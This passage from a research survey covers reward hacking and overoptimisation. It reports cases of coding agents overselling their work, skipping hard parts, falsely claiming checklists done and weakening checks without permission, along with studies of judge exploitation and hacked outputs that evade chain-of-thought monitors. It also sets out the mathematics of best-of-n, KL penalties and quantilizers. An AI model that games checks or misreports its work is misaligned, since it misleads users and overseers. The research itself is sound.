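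The experiment used small models that are now several years old. Its evaluators worked alone for a few minutes and gave a simple verdict, and they might have done better with more time or better tools. Researchers have since reported similar behaviour in much more capable agents, though mostly under less controlled conditions. They have also found judges that a model did not learn to fool during training.

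### One user's account of recent agents

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large, difficult projects, often letting them run for a long time without supervision. The models frequently oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, that differed from ordinary software engineering, or that a program could not easily check.

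Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted partway. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the agent presented the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with existing uses. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

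The agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where nobody would immediately notice the omission. Greenblatt tried telling them to be thorough, then giving them a checklist, then requiring a review by a second agent. He also required the agent to state that it had completed the checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes said so when it had not. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent would cite time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt eventually found a set-up that mostly worked, but it made the agents slower and their output more bloated.

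Other AIs were only moderately good reviewers. They assessed simple cases reasonably well if he told them to be critical and to distrust the worker's own description. But when a worker agent launched its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes led to a lenient review. Persuasive write-ups also convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved things it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so someone who runs several agents in parallel and keeps the best-reviewed result may be selecting for cheating.

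Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it is a mix of habits that earned reward in training, helped along by motivated reasoning. He does not think the agents are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging anything, and he has not seen them lie directly and with obvious intent.

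Greenblatt attributes this behaviour mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders miss skipped work but penalise visible failures, training will favour agents that skip the difficult parts and don't say so. This explanation fits which parts the agents skipped, but Greenblatt infers it from their behaviour and has no direct evidence about how they were graded.

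He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the agents, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks about as difficult, relative to the agents' abilities, as the ones he was giving them. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't help check the work. This last forecast will be hard to score, because it is hard to measure how often agents misreport work that is hard to check.

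His longer-term worry is a situation he calls "Slopolis", in which even very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good in fields where it is hard to tell the difference. AI safety research is one of these fields, and he expects developers to hand much of it over to AI systems.

This evidence comes largely from one person's experience, and Greenblatt says his use is unusual. He pushes agents close to their limits and lets them work unsupervised, and he expects far fewer problems when people work closely with an agent on ordinary programming. Some people told him OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, although he reports that it is less competent on loosely specified tasks. He can't easily compare the two Claude models because his own work changed around when Opus 4.6 came out.

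### Misalignment or lack of skill?

A commenter on the Redwood Research post had seen similar problems but asked how much of the behaviour was misalignment and how much was lack of ability. An agent that gives a wrong account of its work may be misrepresenting it, or may be unable to assess it. The commenter added that a model would ideally say when it lacked an ability, but that current models largely can't tell when they do.

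The best evidence that lack of skill is not the whole explanation is that agents often admitted the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers, and the script produced errors showing that it had failed. The agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked, the agent acknowledged that the script had failed, so it probably had the skill to report this earlier.

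Other cases are less clear, because a direct question can also work as a hint. One agent showed Greenblatt a dataset with a serious flaw and did not mention the flaw until he asked whether it noticed any issues. The question may have made it look for a flaw it had not noticed. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes assume there must be an issue when asked to look for one. A fairer test would ask the same question of agents that had finished their work and agents that had not, and compare their answers. Greenblatt accepts that in many of his examples it is unclear how much of the behavior comes from misalignment and how much from lack of ability.

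Users who rely on an agent's inaccurate report are misled whatever the cause, but the cause affects what would help. If agents can't assess their work, more capable models should report it more accurately. If agents have learned that looking successful is rewarded, more capable models may just get better at looking successful. Both could be true of the same agent.

Some readers thought the account left out two reassuring facts, that current models generally admit mistakes when asked and that they do not seem to be plotting against their developers. Greenblatt largely agreed. Another reader wondered whether an AI that does sloppy work that looks good might even be safer than one that pursues a specific objective too hard. That may be true of a single task, but it is less reassuring if people use the sloppy work to decide whether the next system is safe.

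### How common is overselling?

Greenblatt's post prompted the research organisation Transluce to look for the same behaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, uses sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection recorded by open-source developers, and from Transluce's own work.

Under Transluce's definition, an agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The agent need not intend to mislead, but it must have been able to report accurately. The definition therefore excludes mistakes that the agent plainly lacked the ability to recognise, which partly addresses the question about skill.

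Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written criteria. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and then decided whether to uphold it.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
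| Overselling, severe cases | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening checks without permission, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Weakening checks without permission, severe cases | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about planned software, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user, and it recorded all sixteen choices in a file that later agents would treat as settled. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not see the page, which required a login. It had good reason to expect the link to be there.

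A session counts toward the 34.7% if it contains a single unsupported claim, even about a side issue and even if the agent later corrects it, so the figure does not mean that a third of the work was bad. But the judge could also miss work that an agent left out without saying so. Transluce found such omissions hard to prove and did not try to measure laziness. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules that agents could break.

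Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The models, the tasks and the users' habits may all have contributed to the difference, so neither figure is a general rate for coding agents. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions assessed for overselling used Opus 4.6, one of the two models Greenblatt describes. The study therefore supports his claim that these agents oversell and finds that they also do so in ordinary use. It did not compare easily checked tasks with hard-to-check ones, so it does not test his claim that the problem is concentrated in hard-to-check tasks.

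### Papers written by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, reports a test in which AI agents worked on the research questions of two machine learning papers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and so were unusually well qualified to judge the work, reviewed the results. They scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

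Both reviewers complained that the experiments were poorly motivated, the work contributed nothing new, and the writing was impenetrable. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The other reviewer thought that the results came from choices the agent had made after seeing the data, and that the dense, heavily hedged prose often hid what it had done. Such prose takes longer to check, as did the less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although nobody has shown that training caused the agent to write this way.

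Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been harder on approaches that differed from their own. Still, the result was not very surprising, since respondents to a survey by Kirgis and colleagues gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

AI reviewers were somewhat more favourable in another study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with little novelty or generality. The two studies used different papers and standards, so they don't show that AI reviewers are too lenient. But the second study did not calibrate its reviewers against human decisions, so it is unclear how reliable their ratings are.

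Readers often lack the material to check such papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. By the paper's criteria, none of the systems built on large language models demonstrated an externally validated check within its own research loop.

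### Training against a model's opinion

When a model does the judging, training can amplify any quirk in the judge's preferences. Rogero describes how OpenAI made a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention such creatures, and OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train later models, which spread the habit. A judge's preference for confident claims might have a similar effect and be much harder for users to notice than mentions of goblins.

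Most judges have several weaknesses, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which one a model will exploit first. They trained a small model on maths problems, and a judge model rewarded answers it judged to match the known solution. Some judges accept answers with no mathematical content. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these empty answers and seven judges, and used a separate program, hidden from the model, to determine which answers were correct.

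Let $p$ be how often the model gives a certain kind of empty answer at the start, and $f$ how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If the model gives $N$ answers at each training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

The experiments used 256 answers per step. Suppose the model gives one kind of empty answer 3% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is then about 4.6 accepted answers per step. If the model gives another kind only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. Training is more likely to reinforce the first kind, although someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

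Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. That weakness was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of these runs, and the one the model used most often at the start in only two.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the training method helps to explain why. It compares eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of them, each accepted answer is reinforced with a strength of

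$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

When the judge accepts only one of eight answers, training reinforces that answer with a strength of about 2.5, compared with only 0.54 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts six. Honest attempts at a hard problem mostly fail, so an empty answer that fools the judge is one of the few accepted, and training strongly reinforces it.

A judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers could be easier to exploit. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted some of the empty answers more often, which a test on ordinary answers would not show. A third judge, which the model never exploited, accepted each kind of empty answer at most 0.4% of the time.

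These rates are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens in normal training. Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to give empty answers, which made up about a quarter of the examples in that stage. Without this preparation, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. In six later runs, they reduced the share of empty answers to less than 4%, and exposure still correctly predicted which weakness the model would exploit first. The judges could also compare answers with the known solution, which a judge of a research plan cannot do.

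### Agents that grade themselves

An agent that works for days without supervision may have to decide for itself whether it is making progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent an open-ended task in which success depended on the responses of simulated users. In each cycle, the agent made a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. The agent had no access to the simulated users, but the researchers could measure how each change affected them.

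The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent judged for itself which changes to keep, it kept every one, and the later changes undid 19% of the best result it had reached. Park and Choi call this a "progress mirage". An agent can always produce another change and a reason to think it helps, so its own record shows steady progress whether or not users benefit.

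A separate judge did not solve the problem, even though it could read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false progress. Its errors on the first task therefore seem to come more from the information it had than from its ability to reason.

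Results were better when an evaluator that measured the simulated users' responses decided whether to accept each change than when the agent decided. The agent did not need to see the measurements. It averaged 110 when it learned only whether each change had been accepted, and 113 when it also received the figures. Most of the benefit apparently came from discarding bad changes. Park and Choi present this as a preliminary pilot, and tests with other agents and tasks are needed to show how general the result is.

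Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that training models on a misspecified reward made their behaviour harder to check. The models often kept reasoning about the intended task while their outputs violated it, so a monitor that read their written reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacked outputs on average.

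## How much does it matter whether a system maximises a score or samples from a model?

The theorems about wrong objectives mostly concern maximising systems, which choose whatever scores highest. A language model that has only learned to predict text is a generative system, which samples each output from a distribution learned from data, without using a score. Developers usually start from such a base model and then select high-scoring outputs or train the model to produce them, but they stop well short of the maximum. The damage a flawed score can do depends on how far they raise the score and which method they use.

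### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which compares a model's outputs with those of the base model. If the base model gives output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the new model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely an output has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of that fraction over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

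Suppose a base model answers a question briefly nine times in ten and at length one time in ten. After training, it gives each kind of answer half the time. The KL divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats. If the trained model always answered at length, the divergence would be $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

OpenAI's explanation of the mathematics behind its work on Goodhart's law describes a special case in which a system samples from the base model until an output falls in a chosen set. The system's KL divergence from the base model is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so accepting only the top-scoring 1% of outputs gives a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

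### From sampling to maximising

Plain sampling from the base model has a KL divergence of 0. The simplest way to add optimisation is best-of-n, which draws $n$ samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To find its KL divergence, let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below some level only if all $n$ do, so its $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

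$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 64$ this is about 3.2 nats. Because it grows with the logarithm of $n$, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

The formula is exact if outputs vary continuously and never tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is otherwise only an upper bound. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and yes scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. For long answers the formula is nearly exact, because the model is very unlikely to write the same one twice.

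Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this expression is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces a short proof that rewrites the quantity being maximised as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

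Training of this kind therefore aims at a reweighted base model. In the example above, suppose a long answer earns a reward of 1, a short one earns 0, and the base model writes long answers 10% of the time. The reweighted model writes them 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unchanged, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives a maximiser over the outputs that the base model could produce. Real training only approximates the reweighted model.

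Full maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring output, so its KL divergence from the base model is minus the logarithm of that output's probability under the base model. If the output has 200 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 277 nats. Best-of-n sampling could not reach that divergence with any feasible number of samples.

### A cap on harm

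An agent that samples from ordinary behaviour will rarely do anything unusual, which makes it safer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to keep part of this safety while still favouring high scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution. That distribution might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.

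Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have $Q(a) = 0$. Those inside it keep their relative frequencies, but their total probability rises from $q$ to 1, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. (An action on the boundary may rise by less.) Therefore $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm an action does,

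$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring 1% of a base distribution does at most 100 times as much expected harm as sampling from the whole distribution. If one base action in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's actions will be. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why they score well.

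Best-of-n has a matching bound on expected harm, which is at most $n$ times as high as under plain sampling. This is because best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the output's base probability. A quantilizer with the same bound selects somewhat higher-scoring outputs. An output from the top 1% beats 99.5% of base outputs on average, while the best of 100 samples beats 99.0%. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better than quantilization.

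If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the reweighted base model makes no output more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the base model does. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, that factor is about 148. A full maximiser has no such cap, since it may always choose an action that the base distribution almost never contains.

The cap also addresses an old objection to agents that accept any sufficiently good plan, which is that such an agent might build a maximiser because that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer would do this at most $1/q$ times as often as its base distribution does.

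### When the cap is useless

The bound gives no useful guarantee if the base distribution is too harmful. If one action in 50 is disastrous, a cap of 100 allows disaster every time. An agent that works in many steps can quickly lose the guarantee too. If it picks each of ten actions from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Selecting among complete plans would avoid this multiplication, but it requires a base distribution over complete plans and a way to score them in advance. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

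A base distribution that does well on average doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true reward into the reward that designers stated and a part they left out. The guarantee for overall performance requires an upper limit on the unstated part. Suppose one demonstration in ten has a hidden harm of 90 and each of the others has a hidden benefit of 10. The harms and benefits cancel out, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. But if the harmful demonstrations score highest, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% will copy one every time. Its expected harm is then 90, ten times the base distribution's expected harm of 9 (not counting benefits).

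Carey compared quantilizers with full maximisers and with plain imitation in three simulated environments. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three environments, they achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. In Hopper, where a simulated leg should move forward but the proxy rewards leaning forward, a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. A quantilizer that only approximates the top demonstrations can fall short of its guarantee, so these experiments test the practical method more than the theorem.

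Quantilizers also need a lot of computation. Sampling from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples per output and gains only ten bits of selection, the same as halving the options ten times. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that developers would probably get more capability from using larger models and training them for longer. This weakens the case for using quantilizers to improve performance, but not for using them to limit a system that would otherwise maximise.

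### True value rises, then falls

Designers cannot work out from a cap on harm how much selection is best. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

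The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score $R$ followed different curves for the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the fit at higher values was a prediction.

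For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and $n \approx 150$.

| Samples ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The peak is quite flat. Sampling 64 answers instead of 147 more than halves the number of samples and loses about 1% of the benefit. Ten samples already give most of the improvement, so a cautious choice of $n$ sacrifices little in this example. With $b = 0$, the curve would never turn down.

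The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7 nats if $a/b$ is 2 and about 55 nats if $a/b$ is 3. The best stopping point is therefore very sensitive to $a/b$. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true value began to fall.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, both good and bad. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, so these figures don't mean that one method is safe up to 4 nats and the other up to 10. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning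 reached a higher peak.

Larger proxies and more data improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A comparison of only two policy sizes is weak evidence about how more capable models behave.

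In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

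They attribute the coefficient $b$ mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law described earlier, in which optimisation moves outputs outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help. If developers retrain it $k$ times at even intervals, the fitted formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score higher by $b\,d \log k$. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant between rounds, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

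### What later studies add

Some training methods use people's comparisons directly, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula $d(a - b\log d)$ also described the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true value. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models tended to rely more on simple features such as length.

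*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model can look accurate and still lead best-of-n to select bad answers. Developers usually test the reward model on ordinary outputs of the base model. If its average squared error on those outputs is $\varepsilon^2$, the average among the outputs best-of-n selects can be as high as $n\varepsilon^2$, because best-of-n can make an output up to $n$ times as likely. A rare answer that the reward model scores far too highly barely affects the test result, but with enough samples it will probably appear and be selected.

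Huang and colleagues also show that performance depends on how likely the base model is to produce good answers. Suppose the base model gives the answer designers want with probability 1/100, the true value of an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the reward model's average squared error is 0.01. Their lower bound then implies that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than 0.25 compared with always giving the desired answer. More computation can't remove this limit, but a better base model or reward model can lower it.

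Best-of-n is provably optimal in some cases, if the base model covers good answers well enough and developers choose the number of samples, $n$, correctly, but it gets worse once $n$ is too large. An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises large departures from the base model more heavily, so drawing more samples stops raising the proxy score beyond a certain point. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n peaked and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. Developers still have to set the strength of the penalty.

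*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true value inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select outputs after training. This can't hold for every kind of error, since true value keeps rising when errors are independent and normally distributed. The paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which closely approximates the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of such methods. In the paper's experiments, this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking with little extra computation.

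Earlier studies left open how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with a model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the base model is at most

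$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly as their number grows.

If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 nats, and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only about 37%. Moving further from the base model than the data supports cannot raise this limit, and may lower true value if the proxy is inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs.

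To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for best-of-n and for direct reweighting of the base model, and with both noisy and error-free labels. As in the 2022 experiments, though, they treated a model's scores as the truth.

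### Small average changes can hide large ones

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single output can become, whereas a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average over outputs. If training raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a hundred and keeps the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, although the harmful output has become 10,000 times as common. Best-of-two sampling has a higher divergence, 0.19 nats, but it can at most double any output's probability.

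*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to reward errors, writing the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, as with the power laws discussed earlier.

Suppose a base model's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy scores above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the base model. For $t = 1{,}000$, the policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, which adds at least 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs. The average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence,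 by making its extreme outputs rarer and more extreme.

If the high scores come from error and true value is not itself heavy-tailed, average true value stays near that of the base model. A KL penalty doesn't rule out such a policy, because its divergence from the base model is so small. The formula for the reweighted base model also fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because $Z$ is infinite and no best policy exists. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached a similar conclusion about selecting directly by score.

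Errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value are much less dangerous. If true value $V$ and error $X$ are both normal with variance 1, the reweighted model gains $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in true value, compared with $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ if the reward were perfect. The error reduces the gain by about 29%, but true value still rises as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ increases.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models to find out which case applies in practice. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored especially highly. The best one was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats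 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of possible text, so it could have missed more dangerous strings.

The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, which can still raise true value. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse.

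Capping the reward prevents this failure but may introduce another. A stock-trading agent whose recorded gains and losses are capped has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if they depend on true value. For example, a reward model might score excellent answers exactly but make large, normally distributed errors on ordinary ones. It could be right on average for both groups, yet nearly all of its highest scores would go to ordinary answers that it had greatly overrated. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw true value fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the fall. If they are right, the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

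### Finding the peak requires checking

Developers cannot tell from the proxy score alone when to stop, because it rises both before and after the true value peaks. The same proxy scores can occur whether the true value falls after 150 samples or never falls. Developers therefore have to measure true value on at least some of the selected outputs.

Where the truth is available, they can do this efficiently for best-of-n. Suppose they draw $N$ outputs for a prompt and rank them by proxy score, from 1 for the lowest to $N$ for the highest. The output with rank $k$ would be the best of $n$ randomly chosen outputs with probability

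$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting the true values by these probabilities estimates how well best-of-n would perform, and the same outputs can be reused for every $n$ up to $N$. Low-ranked outputs have little effect on the estimate. With 1,000 outputs, the best of 64 comes from the top 100 more than 99.9% of the time, so evaluators can leave most of the rest unchecked.

They still need enough prompts. Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. If the selected outputs vary about as much, checking one output for each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the mean score. In the example above, that would probably be enough to detect the fall from 1.00 to 0.66, but not the smaller fall from 1.00 to 0.95, which matters less.

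This method depends on a measurement that developers can't make when the objective is unverifiable. If evaluators see only part of what happened, apparent value may keep rising after true value has started to fall. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, evaluators approved more of the model's answers after training, although correctness had barely changed. Developers who used that approval to decide when to stop would have continued too long. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments leave out the gap between labels and intent, and OpenAI also assumes access to the true objective in its explanation.

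Developers can use the cap on harm without finding a peak, but they must know how often the base model produces harmful outputs. To keep harmful outputs below one in 1,000 when choosing the best of 100, they need a base rate below one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, they would have to check about 300,000 base outputs with a reliable method and find no harmful ones. For work that nobody can check, they could use a stopping point from a similar task with known answers. But $a$ and $b$ change with the reward model and its data, and evaluators may miss different kinds of errors on the new task, so that stopping point could easily be wrong.

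## Do generative systems avoid these failures?

A model that only imitates gets no reward for fooling anyone. Training makes the demonstrations in its data more probable by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is what a demonstrator wrote in situation $x_i$, and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The formula has no term for an evaluator's opinion of the model's own outputs.

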